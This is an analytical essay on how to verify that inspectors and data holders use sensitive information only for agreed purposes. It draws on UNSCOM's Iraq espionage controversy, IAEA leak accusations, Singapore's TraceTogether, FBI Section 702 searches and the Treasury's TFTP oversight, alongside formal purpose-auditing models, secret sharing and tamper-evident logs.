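The UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) in April 1991, after the Gulf War, to eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, and Iraq had no right to refuse. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries. *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (Tucker 1996), written by a former inspector, says the experts were not to take instructions from any government while on a mission. UNSCOM's first chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekeus, told Lynch (1999), in *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*, that the experts also had to sign a contract promising never to reveal what they found to their governments or the public.

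UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Iraq, but this was of little use when they did not know where to look. Iraq said only ten scientists had worked on biological warfare before the war, but UNSCOM eventually found that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had. UNSCOM therefore accepted satellite photographs and defectors' reports from governments. The United States also lent it a U-2 spy plane, and UNSCOM's analysts could keep the film.

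In 1995 an Iraqi general, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and described how Iraq hid its weapons. The units that moved the weapons around the country also guarded President Saddam Hussein, so tracking the weapons meant tracking his bodyguards. TIME reported in January 1999 that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US marine, persuaded Israeli intelligence to provide radio scanners. Inspectors carried the scanners in backpacks and recorded the guards' radio and telephone conversations. British analysts worked through thousands of hours of tape, about 99 per cent of it useless.

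UNSCOM's leaders knew about this eavesdropping and considered it part of the search for weapons, but they did not control the data it produced. In September 1996 Ekeus gave the director of the CIA a memo about three joint "special collection missions" since January. He complained that UNSCOM had been unable to get the data from any of them, according to Gellman (1999) in *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role*.

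In the spring of 1998 American agencies replaced the backpacks with hidden automatic devices, which sent the intercepted signals by satellite to the National Security Agency (NSA). Accounts differ on what UNSCOM received in return. Ritter said that UNSCOM's new chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, had approved an American takeover, and that the Americans had not given UNSCOM a single briefing by the time Ritter resigned in August. Butler called the claim that he had handed over control "completely false". According to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, American officials said they gave Butler and his American deputy whatever concerned banned weapons and kept the rest. *The Case of the Spies Without a Country* (Weiner, 1999) reported that only a handful of Americans, Britons, Australians and New Zealanders had full access. By all these accounts,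 most of the governments that had sent inspectors did not know what the system was picking up.

### The antennas in the camera relays

UNSCOM also had a video system that eventually covered more than 300 Iraqi weapons sites and research facilities. At first inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, the cameras began sending pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations, which American technicians installed and maintained.

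According to the Washington Post report *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N* (Gellman, 1999), the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden extra antennas in the relay stations. The antennas picked up the Iraqi army's microwave links, narrow beams that usually run from one hilltop to another and are hard to intercept from aircraft or satellites. The operatives placed some of the relays near important points in the army's network.

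This operation had almost nothing to do with banned weapons. One inspector told the newspaper that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi army corps' "troop rotation policy". The US government chose not to tell Ekeus or Butler about the operation. An American official said the agencies wanted their own access to Iraqi military communications in case UNSCOM stopped operating. Officials said they had considered that the operation might discredit arms control, but thought it was unlikely to be discovered and that the stakes justified the risk.

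The newspaper's sources said the CIA did tell Charles Duelfer, the American deputy to both chairmen, so that he could keep UNSCOM's headquarters staff from interfering. Duelfer, who was on loan from the State Department, did not return the newspaper's calls.

The evidence for the hidden antennas comes from documents and American government employees, most of whom spoke anonymously. Ekeus did not believe the story. He said the relays stood in the open and Iraqi technicians, who were always taking them apart, would have noticed anything out of place. His objection is reasonable, although an extra antenna is easier to hide in a radio relay than in most other equipment. In late February 1999, a State Department spokesman dismissed charges of espionage inside UNSCOM as helpful only to Saddam Hussein's propaganda. After the newspaper described the antennas, the department would neither confirm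 nor deny the story.

UNSCOM's technical staff detected short bursts of radio from the ground whenever a U-2 flew over, but could not find the source. An Iranian agent in Baghdad also noticed encrypted transmissions and told Tehran that the Americans might be running a listening operation from the UN's headquarters in the city. British intelligence intercepted that message and asked the NSA about it in May 1997, apparently without getting an answer. Iran therefore suspected American eavesdropping under UN cover almost two years before the relays became public.

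### From inspection files to bombing targets

On 16 December 1998 UNSCOM's staff left Iraq, and American and British forces began four days of air strikes called Operation Desert Fox. The official target list had 100 entries:

| Official category | Targets |
|---|---|
| Air defences | 34 |
| Command and control, including palaces and ministries | 20 |
| Security for weapons of mass destruction | 18 |
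| Weapons industry and production | 12 |
| Republican Guard, an elite part of the army | 9 |
| Airfields | 6 |
| Economic | 1 |

The 18 "security" targets were mostly headquarters and barracks of the units that guarded Saddam Hussein. Counting them as weapons sites brings the weapons total to 30. But William Arkin, a defence analyst writing in The Washington Post in January 1999, grouped the targets differently and concluded that 49 of the 100 were part of the regime itself.

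Arkin had studied the list and corresponded with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. He reported that UNSCOM's folders on the buildings it wanted to inspect became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used. UNSCOM was already monitoring the suspected missile factories by camera, and its inspectors had catalogued the machines there that Iraq could not replace.

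The evidence that the intercepted conversations helped to choose targets is weaker. Lynch thought it unclear whether the United States had used them this way. Officials told TIME that the devices recorded details of possible targets but helped "only moderately", because the United States already had many other sources in Iraq. The inspectors' ordinary files may have been more useful for bombing than the recordings.

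American agencies may not have needed the files. A senior American official told reporters in January 1999 that the people his government had lent to UNSCOM worked only for UNSCOM while they were there, but that "afterwards, of course," they were debriefed. If inspectors disclosed their findings in those debriefings, they broke the confidentiality contract Ekeus described.

### The American defence

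The Clinton administration pointed out that UNSCOM had asked for help and that UN resolutions required governments to give it. Officials described any other intelligence as a by-product of the search for weapons (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). They blamed Iraq for using the same units both to hide weapons and to protect its president. Butler denied that UNSCOM had ever spied for anybody.

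Ira Jacobs, who took part in UNSCOM missions between 1995 and 1998, thought the inspectors could not have done their job without working as an intelligence service. *UNSCOM* (Jacobs, 1999) compares their methods with the Canadian military's definitions of intelligence, under which interviews count as human intelligence, camera footage as imagery intelligence, and soil and dust analysis as another recognised type.

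This is a good defence of the scanners, because UNSCOM's chairmen had agreed to the listening, and anyone who listens to bodyguards to find hidden missiles will also hear where the president is going. That makes the scanners a case of function creep in an approved system, but it does not justify keeping the recordings from UNSCOM, which was supposed to be in charge. The defence does not apply at all to the relay antennas, which were a separate spying operation that used UNSCOM as cover. Springer points out in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation was unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate and that UNSCOM did not know about it.

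### The end of UNSCOM

Gellman reported on 6 January 1999 that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had evidence he considered convincing that inspectors had helped American intelligence against the Iraqi regime. Annan's spokesman replied the same day that the UN had "only rumours" (United Nations, *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence*, 1999), and that Annan knew little about UNSCOM's daily work because it reported to the Security Council, not to him. Annan had asked Butler about the allegations, and Butler had denied them. A source close to Annan's staff told Lippman and Goshko that Annan wanted Butler out but could not risk an open quarrel with Washington.

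UNSCOM was in trouble before the spying reports. Iraq had banned inspections in August 1998 and other monitoring in October, and it did not let UNSCOM return after the bombing. Russia, France and China wanted a less confrontational approach. Officials and diplomats told Crossette (1999), in *Reports of U.S. Spying Dim Outlook for Iraq Inspections*, that the reports made a revival even less likely. In February Butler announced that he would not seek another term.

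In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Britain's official inquiry into the Iraq war later wrote in *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002* that this decision reflected the allegations of partiality and spying. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq until November 2002, almost four years after UNSCOM left.

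### The successor's data rules

In March 1999 a United Nations panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended that intelligence should flow from governments to inspectors and never back. The United Nations (2000) plan for UNMOVIC turned this into rules:

- Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. Experts whom governments paid could work there only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. This was partly to keep national agents out of the teams, according to the Arms Control Association.
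- Apart from the chairman, one office would be the only entry point for governments' intelligence, and it would share sensitive information only with people the chairman named.
- UNMOVIC's own technical division would be responsible for installing and maintaining all monitoring equipment.

The equipment rule addressed the weakness in the camera relays that the American technicians had reportedly exploited. By January 2002, only UNMOVIC's chairman and a New Zealand general received intelligence from governments, according to the Washington Institute's *Nuclear Arms Inspections in Iraq* (2002).

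UNMOVIC's chairman, Hans Blix, said in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that it would give intelligence agencies nothing in return for their information. He said finding Saddam Hussein was not its job, and that if he discovered staff working for another agency, "I will throw them out". Still, Blix accepted that he might have to tell intelligence agencies what interested him. Agencies can infer from such questions what the inspectors know and where they plan to look.

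The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, thought the one-way rule went too far. If inspectors visit a building because of a defector's tip and find nothing, the government that passed on the tip needs to know, so that it can trust the defector less and send better information. The institute said that this kind of controlled exchange had been critical to many of the most successful inspections of the 1990s.

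The one-way rule did make inspections less efficient. But governments could still learn some results from UNMOVIC's reports to the Security Council, and UNSCOM's experience shows how hard it is to limit a two-way exchange to banned weapons. The new rules had a larger gap, because they could not control what inspectors told their governments after going home. UNMOVIC planned to call up outside specialists for individual missions, and a weapons scientist on a UN contract would still remember details such as the layout of a building.

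### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

Iran accuses the IAEA of passing Iranian secrets to Israel. On 10 June 2025, three days before Israel began bombing Iran, the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an unnamed intelligence source, according to TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*. The source said Iranian agents had obtained secret Israeli documents, which supposedly showed that the IAEA had given Israel confidential Iranian letters and the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated.

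Another Iranian outlet published a first batch of documents two days later. It included an Israeli request to meet Rafael Grossi, now head of the IAEA, made when he chaired a group of nuclear exporting countries. It also included emails about a possible university panel between Israel's ambassador to the IAEA and someone called Ali. The outlet said Ali represented the IAEA but gave no proof, according to Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel*. Israel Hayom is an Israeli newspaper and hardly neutral, but the documents it describes are ordinary diplomatic correspondence and don't show anyone handing over a letter or a scientist's name.

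Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, made a more specific claim in November 2025. He said the first site struck was a plant that made fuel plates for a research reactor in Tehran, and that only the IAEA had information about its location, according to Iran International's *Iran says strikes on nuclear sites undermined UN watchdog’s credibility* (2025). This cannot be literally true, because the Iranians who built and worked at the plant also knew where it was. In November 2026 he accused Grossi personally of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026).

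According to Israel Hayom, Grossi responded to the story of the stolen archive by saying that the papers probably concerned Soreq, an Israeli nuclear research centre that the IAEA inspects. That would explain why Israel had correspondence with the agency, but it does not directly answer the charge of leaking. The IAEA's agreements with states require it to keep their information confidential. Eslami also complained that the agency had not condemned the strikes, but *Implications of Strikes on Iran's Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British think tank RUSI, notes that Grossi has repeatedly condemned attacks on nuclear sites.

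The accusation is hard to prove because Israel had other ways to get the same information. In 2018 Israeli agents stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. The UN Security Council published the name of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the best-known of the murdered scientists, in a sanctions list in 2007, thirteen years before his death, so his killing is not evidence that the IAEA leaked his name. Israel said that its own intelligence had led it to strike in 2025, which is quite plausible, though it would probably have said the same if it had used IAEA information.

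The IAEA cannot easily refute the accusation either. It would have to show that nobody with access to Iran's files had ever copied one, and an outside investigator could not check this without seeing the secrets. A government may also not need a spy inside the IAEA to learn what inspectors found, because the agency sends its confidential reports on Iran to member states, including the United States. Journalists often get these reports at once. The Associated Press obtained one in November 2026 on the day the agency circulated it, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*.

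UNSCOM's history makes Iran's suspicion reasonable, but it does not show that the accusation is true. American officials and documents eventually supported much of what Iraq had said. Nothing comparable has come out of Israel or the IAEA, and Iran's claim still has little public evidence behind it.

The accusation nevertheless became part of Iran's case for keeping inspectors out. In July 2025 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA until Iran received assurances about the safety of its nuclear sites and scientists. RUSI warns that other states may conclude from the strikes that openness with the IAEA helps their enemies find targets. States could fear this even without a leak, since the bombs fell on sites that Iran had declared.

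### Singapore's contact-tracing data

Singapore's government launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to find people who had been near someone with Covid-19. Phones with the app, and later small electronic tokens, exchanged Bluetooth signals and recorded which devices had been nearby. Each device kept its records for 25 days and passed them to the health authorities only if the owner was infected. In June 2020 the minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data was "purely for contact tracing. Period."

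By January 2021 about 4.2 million people, or 78 per cent of residents, were using the system. The government had announced that people would soon need it to enter places such as shopping centres and workplaces. On 4 January a junior home affairs minister told parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The country's Criminal Procedure Code already allowed them to demand any data they needed, and they had used this power once to seek TraceTogether data, in a murder case. Balakrishnan said he had not been thinking of the code when he made his promise.

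The police had therefore acted lawfully, although the government had told the public that nobody would use the data in this way. In February parliament limited police access to investigations of seven categories of serious crime, including murder, terrorism and kidnapping, and set a penalty of up to two years in prison for other uses of the data. This left the police with more access than Balakrishnan had promised but less than the code had allowed.

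TraceTogether remained widely used, with more than 90 per cent of residents using it by May 2021. This is weak evidence of trust, because residents needed it to go about their daily lives. The government closed the system in February 2023 and said it had deleted the data, except for the records in the murder case.

### Improper searches by the FBI

The Singapore dispute was about what the law allowed, but in the United States the FBI broke existing rules for the foreign-interception programme that the privacy board found useful in 2014. The programme, which Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows without a warrant for each target, also collects messages that Americans exchange with those targets. The FBI could search its share of the data for an American's name only if the search was reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

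The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the programme largely in secret, called the FBI's violations "persistent and widespread" in an April 2022 opinion. The opinion, which the government released in May 2023, revealed more than 278,000 improper searches over several years. One analyst searched for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and the Justice Department found that only eight had enough connection to foreign influence to justify a search. FBI staff also searched for 133 people arrested during the protests after the murder of George Floyd in 2020.

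Some of these searches happened because the FBI's computer system included the foreign-intelligence data unless the user excluded it. In 2021 and 2022 the FBI made exclusion the default and required a lawyer's approval for searches of large batches of names. Searches for Americans fell from almost 3 million in the year to November 2021 to about 57,000 in the year to November 2023. One investigation of foreign hackers accounted for roughly 1.9 million of the earlier searches. Excluding those, the number still fell by about 95 per cent, so a large share of the searches had evidently been made out of habit rather than need.

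The violations were discovered because the FBI's system recorded the searches. Justice Department lawyers reviewed samples of these records and reported violations to the court. UNSCOM's chairmen had no comparable record of what the relay stations were picking up.

In April 2024 a proposal to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching the data for Americans' communications failed in the House of Representatives on a 212 to 212 vote. Congress renewed the programme for two years and, with some exceptions, banned searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

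## Why use for safety alone is hard to verify

A state that diverts plutonium from a store has less left to show inspectors, but an official who copies an inspection file leaves the original unchanged, so a check of the archive will find nothing missing. Use of the copy may also leave no trace. For example, a foreign air force could use it to choose targets, or an engineer could read it once and remember a useful temperature while designing a rival product.

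Checking whether inspectors misuse data is harder than checking a stockpile. Forbidden material is physical and has to be kept somewhere, but misuse of data that inspectors were entitled to collect often differs from proper use only in their reason for looking at it.

Under the legal principle of purpose limitation, whether an organisation may use personal data depends partly on its reason for using it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, requires organisations to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids them to process it in ways that conflict with those purposes. They must also collect no more than those purposes require and erase the data once it is no longer necessary. Fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

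Basin, Debois and Hildebrandt explain in *On Purpose and by Necessity* why an auditor can't check compliance just by inspecting a computer system. Access controls determine who may open a record, but a bank employee who may look up a balance to serve a customer can also look it up to sell the figure to a credit agency. The program's code doesn't specify a purpose either. The staff of an online shop could use the same function to tell customers about a late delivery, advertise a cat-food dispenser or ask for votes.

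### What it means to act for a purpose

An auditor needs a definition of purpose before checking what an action was for. Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), proposed that an action is for a purpose if it belongs to a plan that best serves that purpose. The plan doesn't have to succeed, so a test that a doctor orders to reach a diagnosis is for diagnosis even if the test fails.

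A survey of 187 people tested this definition against ordinary usage, using stories about a hospital that may share records with an outside specialist only for treatment. In one story, the case worker planned to treat the patient, but the treatment failed, and 95 per cent said the worker had obeyed the rule. In another, the worker planned only to cut costs, but the specialist happened to cure the patient, and 71 per cent said the worker had not obeyed it. Most people evidently judged the plan rather than the outcome, though they may have done so partly because the stories mentioned the plan explicitly.

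To define "best serves", the paper uses a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning when outcomes are uncertain. It consists of:

- a set of states that the world can be in;
- a set of actions that the planner can take;
- the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action;
- a reward for each action in each state, which measures how well it serves the purpose;
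- a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A strategy picks an action for every state. If *r*₀, *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, the best strategy is the one with the highest expected value of

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

The purpose affects only the rewards. A doctor who wants to cure patients and one who wants to collect fees face the same patients and the same odds, but they value the results differently. Tschantz and colleagues also rule out redundant actions, which a planner could omit without serving the purpose any less.

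Rules about purpose come in two forms. An "only for" rule lists the permitted purposes and forbids all others, as when American health-privacy law limits the use of medical records to purposes such as treatment and billing. A "not for" rule forbids one purpose and does not restrict the others, as when Yahoo promised not to use the content of e-mails for marketing. An inspection agreement could contain both, for example by allowing data to be used only for checking compliance with the treaty and explicitly forbidding its use for espionage.

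### One log, two motives

Suppose an inspector tests a tank at a chemical plant with a quick instrument. In 90 per cent of cases the reading shows whether the contents are lawful, and in the rest it is unclear. The inspector can also copy the plant's process records, which contain trade secrets and settle the question after 80 per cent of unclear readings. For the purpose of safety, a settled question scores 10 points and an unsettled one scores 2. Copying the records takes one extra step, and the discount factor is 0.9.

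After a clear reading, closing the file at once is worth 10 points, while copying the records first lowers this to 0.9 × 10 = 9. An inspector who cares only about safety therefore doesn't copy them. After an unclear reading, closing the file is worth 2 points, and copying the records is worth

0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2) = 7.56,

so the same inspector copies them. A spy, who gets 10 points for copying the records and nothing for anything else, copies them after either reading.

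| What the log shows | Fits a safety plan | Fits a spying plan | "Only for safety" | "Not for spying" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear reading, file closed | Yes | No | Undecided | Kept |
| Clear reading, records copied | No | Yes | Broken | Undecided |
| Unclear reading, records copied | Yes | Yes | Undecided | Undecided |
| Unclear reading, file closed | No | No | Broken | Kept |

The verdicts follow the auditing method of Tschantz and colleagues. An auditor can prove that somebody broke an "only for" rule by showing that no plan for the permitted purpose would have produced the log. The auditor can't prove that somebody kept the rule, because a different purpose might have led to the same actions. With a "not for" rule, the auditor can prove that somebody kept it but not that somebody broke it.

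On this account, an inspector who closes the file after an unclear reading breaks the "only for" rule, even though the most likely explanation is haste. Finding a breach is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove that anyone was spying.

When the reading is unclear and the inspector copies the records, the log is consistent with both motives, so auditors can't tell which one the inspector had. Tschantz and colleagues think compliance is practically impossible to prove in realistic cases, but that this matters little because the person is at least behaving as the rule requires. That is reasonable for their main example, a doctor who sends an X-ray to his own private practice, because a patient who needed the test benefits whether the doctor wanted a diagnosis or a fee. It is much less reassuring for the chemical plant, because the harm comes later, when the inspector passes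 the records to a competitor.

Auditing still limits how much a spy can collect. In 100 inspections, a careful spy who copies records only when a reading really is unclear gets about ten sets, the same as an honest inspector. A greedier spy who reports 30 unclear readings will stand out, because the number would normally differ from ten by only about three.

These conclusions depend on the numbers in the model, which the inspector and the host may dispute. In this example, copying the records after an unclear reading is the best plan for safety even if the records have only a 3 per cent chance of settling the question. The model gives no weight to the plant's secrets, so even a small gain in safety can justify a large intrusion. The host would need a separate rule to limit such intrusions.

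The parties could agree on a model beforehand and turn it into a simple instruction, such as "copy process records only after an unclear reading". Tschantz and colleagues did something similar for doctors with access to a regional store of medical records. In simulations where each patient had a one in 10,000 chance of being the next to need care, reading a patient's record was justified only if it improved treatment about 9,700 times as much as general study would. A hospital could reasonably turn that into a ban on reading records without a particular reason to expect the patient. But the models grow quickly as patients are added. A model with two patients had 1,088 states, one with three had 16,250, and one with five would have about 5.9 million. A single check of the three-patient model took up to 70 minutes on a small laptop.

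The table is also valid only if the log is complete. If an inspector can photograph the records without creating a log entry, a log that shows a clear reading and a closed file no longer proves that no spying occurred. The antennas hidden in the camera relays in Iraq would not have appeared in any log the UN inspectors kept.

### Whether a secret influenced a decision

A log may show that someone opened a record without showing which part of it they used. Tschantz, Datta and Wing extended their theory to this problem in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use* (2013). Their example is an advertising network that has promised not to use visitors' gender for marketing, but its database returns gender along with other details.

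The network can show one of three advertisements. The first is worth 9 points if the visitor is a woman and 3 if the visitor is a man, the second is worth 3 for a woman and 9 for a man, and the third is worth 7 for everybody. A network that looks up the visitor's gender can always choose an advertisement worth 9, or 8.1 after the discount for the extra step. A network that doesn't know the gender would average only 6 with either of the first two, so it shows everybody the third.

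The researchers model a promise not to use information by simulating ignorance of it. In their extended decision process, the planner can't see the true state of the world and has to infer it from observations. Observations that differ only in the forbidden detail count as the same, and the auditor works out the best plan for someone who couldn't tell them apart.

This leads to two definitions of compliance. Under the "cognitive" definition, the network must have chosen without using the visitor's gender. Under the weaker "behaviourist" definition, its actions need only match those of a network that didn't know the gender. An auditor who sees only the actions can't check the cognitive definition, because a network that shows a visitor the compromise advertisement may have kept its promise or may have taken a kickback from the advertiser.

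Computer scientists have a test, called noninterference, for whether a secret influences a system. A system passes if changing only the secret never changes what the system does. The test compares at least two runs, but an auditor of real events usually sees only one.

Suppose an inspector learns that fulfilling a contract would cost a factory €100 million, and a rival company from the inspector's home country then wins the contract with a bid of €98 million. To find out whether the secret figure influenced the bid, somebody would have to know what the rival would have bid if the factory's cost had been €90 million. If it would still have bid €98 million, the secret made no difference. Nobody can test this, because a tender can't be rerun with a different figure the way software can.

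The comparison is easier when there are many similar decisions. An auditor could check whether the advertising network treats women and men differently. Similarly, an auditor could compare a company's bids against factories that inspectors had visited with its bids against other factories. This might reveal a pattern, though the pattern could have an innocent cause. Governments start too few wars to allow such a comparison for military targets.

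Behaviour that perfectly matches what is permitted can still leak information. If there are two equally good versions of the compromise advertisement, the network can show one to women and the other to men. Each choice looks innocent, but anyone who knows the code learns the visitor's gender. An inspectorate with two equally good dates for its next visit could likewise signal the answer to one secret yes-or-no question by choosing Monday for yes and Tuesday for no.

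Tschantz and colleagues suggest ensuring that only one plan is best, making the secret optional and burdensome to learn, or making the planner commit to a plan before learning it. An inspectorate could do the last by setting the date of the next visit before anyone opens the results of the current one.

### Why nobody can prove deletion

An agreement can require inspectors to delete data once they have finished with it, but the host can't verify the deletion. A party can easily prove that it has a file. The checker asks for the hash of the file combined with a fresh random number, and only somebody with access to the file can answer correctly. There is no equivalent test for deletion, because a party that has kept the file can pretend that it can't answer.

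A host can watch an inspector wipe a disk and confirm that the disk is blank, but the information may still exist on a backup, in a printout or on somebody's phone. To prove deletion, the inspector would have to show that no copy exists anywhere. Even then, people may remember what they saw.

Honest organisations also lose track of copies. The US Treasury searches international bank-transfer data for terrorist finance under an agreement with the European Union, and must delete any data it hasn't extracted within five years. According to the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), the Treasury discovered and reported in September 2020 that it still had a copy of raw data from April 2015. Staff had saved it by mistake while moving files to new storage, even though outside auditors were monitoring the move. Analysts couldn't search the copy,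 and a week later the auditors watched its deletion and verified that no backups existed. A government that wanted to keep a secret copy would have stored it somewhere the auditors didn't know about.

It can also be unclear when the deadline for deleting data has arrived. Basin and colleagues note that several parts of a large computer system may use the same data for different purposes, so one part may still need the data after another has finished with it.

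Deletion is easier to guarantee if the inspectors have never held readable data. If they store an encrypted recording and only the host has the key, the host can make every copy unreadable by destroying the key, unless someone breaks the encryption. But once the inspectors decrypt the recording to watch it, they may keep a readable copy.

The same problem affects data that governments share with each other. In October, Euronews' *The Hague wants EU police data deals to end after ‘regime change’* (2026) reported on a Dutch proposal for a "kill switch" in the EU's police-data agreements with other countries. The switch could stop new transfers, but Europeans would have no way to confirm that a new regime had deleted the data it already held.

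### Collecting less and keeping the data at home

The safest way to prevent the misuse of data is not to collect it, because then nobody has to trust a promise about its use. Basin and colleagues suggest listing an organisation's processes and the kinds of data that each collects and uses. An inspectorate could make such a list for a plutonium store. Stocktaking would need the containers' numbers and weights, but if no process used the night guards' names, inspectors would have no reason to record them.

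Collecting less data does not protect the data that inspectors still need. It is also hard when the purpose is to find unknown people. The Treasury's requests for bank-transfer data must be as narrow as possible, and it takes only 17 per cent of the available message types. A review of its requests for 2019 and 2020 recommended dropping two message types and three jurisdictions, and adding three other jurisdictions. The volume of data still rose slightly over the three years to November 2021, because banks sent more messages of the types it requested. Statewatch's *Implementation of the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program (TFTP) Agreement* quotes Europol's data-protection supervisors, who described the transfers as "massive data sets - mostly of non-suspects" and saw "a clear tension" between narrowing the requests and the nature of the programme.

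Another approach leaves the data with the inspected party and releases only the result of an agreed program, as in the sealed-chip tests of AI models. Inspectors then can't browse the data or run a query years later that nobody had agreed to.

The inspecting party can still misuse the answer. If the program reports that a particular tunnel contains enriched uranium, that is enough to choose a target, even if the program protected all other information. The method works best when the answer is harmless to the inspected party, such as confirmation that a model passed a test.

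### Splitting the key and chaining the log

If inspectors do have to hold sensitive data, several parties can share control over who reads it. They encrypt the data and split the key. In a method that the Israeli cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Say the key is 7 and the line is

*y* = 7 + 3*x*.

The first party gets the height of the line at *x* = 1, which is 10. The second gets 13, the height at *x* = 2, and the third gets 16, the height at *x* = 3. Any two of them can draw the line and read off the key, 7. One share alone doesn't reveal the key, because lines with any key can pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps round like a clock, so that one share gives no hint of the key.

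Suppose the host, the inspectorate and a neutral state each hold a share of the key to a plant's camera recordings, and any two shares can open them. This stops an inspector acting alone, or a thief who steals one share. But the inspectorate and the neutral state could open the recordings together without telling the host. If all three shares are required, the host can prevent this, but it can also block a legitimate investigation. Either way, the key holders approve the reason the inspector gives, which may not be the real one, and somebody then has a readable recording.

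A log of who opened which records makes misuse easier to discover, as the FBI's search records did, provided nobody can secretly rewrite it. One common design makes each entry include the hash of the entry before it. If somebody changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, so they would have to rewrite every later entry to hide the change. If the inspectorate gives the host the latest hash every evening, even a complete rewrite will fail to match the hashes the host already has.

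The host doesn't learn what is in the entries, so this can work even when the investigations are secret. If several parties receive hashes, they need to compare them, because a dishonest inspectorate could keep two logs and show different logs to different parties.

A tamper-evident log stops people from erasing a recorded search, but they can still enter a false reason for it, and the log can't record what they do with a photograph of the screen. Software can look for requests that differ from earlier ones with the same stated purpose, but Tschantz and colleagues warn that this doesn't catch all misuse or clear all proper use. An auditor may also demand an explanation and check whether it fits the recorded actions, which makes lying harder but doesn't expose a lie that fits those actions.

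### Overseers inside the US Treasury

The bank-transfer programme combines several of these safeguards with resident overseers, who watch the searches as analysts make them. Shortly after the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over data stored in the United States. In January 2010 SWIFT stopped storing every message in both Europe and America, so the Treasury needed an agreement with the EU to keep getting European data. The European Parliament rejected the first version but accepted a revised one, which took effect that August.

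Under the agreement, a search goes through four steps:

1. The Treasury asks, usually once a month, for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol checks that the request is justified and narrow enough.
2. SWIFT sends the data, which the Treasury keeps on a system with no connection to any other database.
3. An analyst enters evidence that the subject of the search has a link to terrorism. The system won't run a search without an entry, and it aborts any search that could return more than 10,000 leads.
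4. Overseers check the search, usually as it happens and always within one working day. The European Commission appoints one of them and SWIFT appoints the others.

In the three years to November 2021, analysts made 29,807 searches, according to the European Commission. The overseers checked all of them and questioned 697, or 2.3 per cent, mostly as routine audits. They stopped 22 at the time and blocked another 92 afterwards, a total of 114, or 0.38 per cent of all searches. About half of these had terms that were too broad or contained a slip, such as a misspelt name or two swapped digits in an account number. In the other half, the subject's link to terrorism was too weak.

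A refusal rate this low could mean that the analysts were careful or the overseers were lenient. The roughly 56 refusals for weak links at least show that the overseers objected to more than typing errors. They could withhold results until they were satisfied, and an overseer with that power would probably have stopped the FBI's search for 19,000 campaign donors. In 2020 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the bulk collection of telephone records, found that the programme protected privacy appropriately.

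The overseers' independence has limits. They need American security clearances and work in rooms that the Treasury provides. Visiting European reviewers check their work lightly every few years. In 2022 the reviewers examined 20 randomly chosen searches and found no breach, though the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were still under way. From that sample, they could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than 14 per cent of all searches, or about 4,100, were faulty. To bring that limit below 1 per cent, they would have needed to check 299 searches and find no breach. The 2022 review was still an improvement on the one published by the European Commission (2012), which included no checks based on the log files.

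Europol's approval of the monthly requests is a weaker safeguard. It approved all 33 requests in the period, in two days on average, and has never found that a request broke the rules. The requests may all have followed the rules, since the Treasury had generally adopted Europol's suggestions on earlier ones. But Europol also benefits from the programme. It receives almost half of the leads, and the Commission stresses the need to keep Europol's cooperation with the Treasury separate from its checks.

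The overseers can stop an analyst from searching for a neighbour or a journalist with no link to terrorism, but they have much less influence over what happens to the results of a search they approve. In the same three years the Treasury sent 58,729 leads to Europol and EU governments, and 132 reports to other countries. Recipients may use the information only for counter-terrorism, but the Treasury told the reviewers that it "does not and could not track" where recipients had used it to gather evidence for court proceedings.

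The five-year limit also doesn't apply to messages that an analyst has opened. The Treasury may keep these for as long as an investigation needs them, but analysts look at most of them for a few seconds and never use them. The reviewers got no assurance that these unused messages are ever deleted. The Treasury was working on software that would return them to the main database, where the five-year limit would apply.

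People whose payments are in the database can do little to check on it. They can ask, through their national data-protection authority, whether the Treasury has respected their rights, but they have no right to learn whether it holds their data. Nobody made such a request during the three years.

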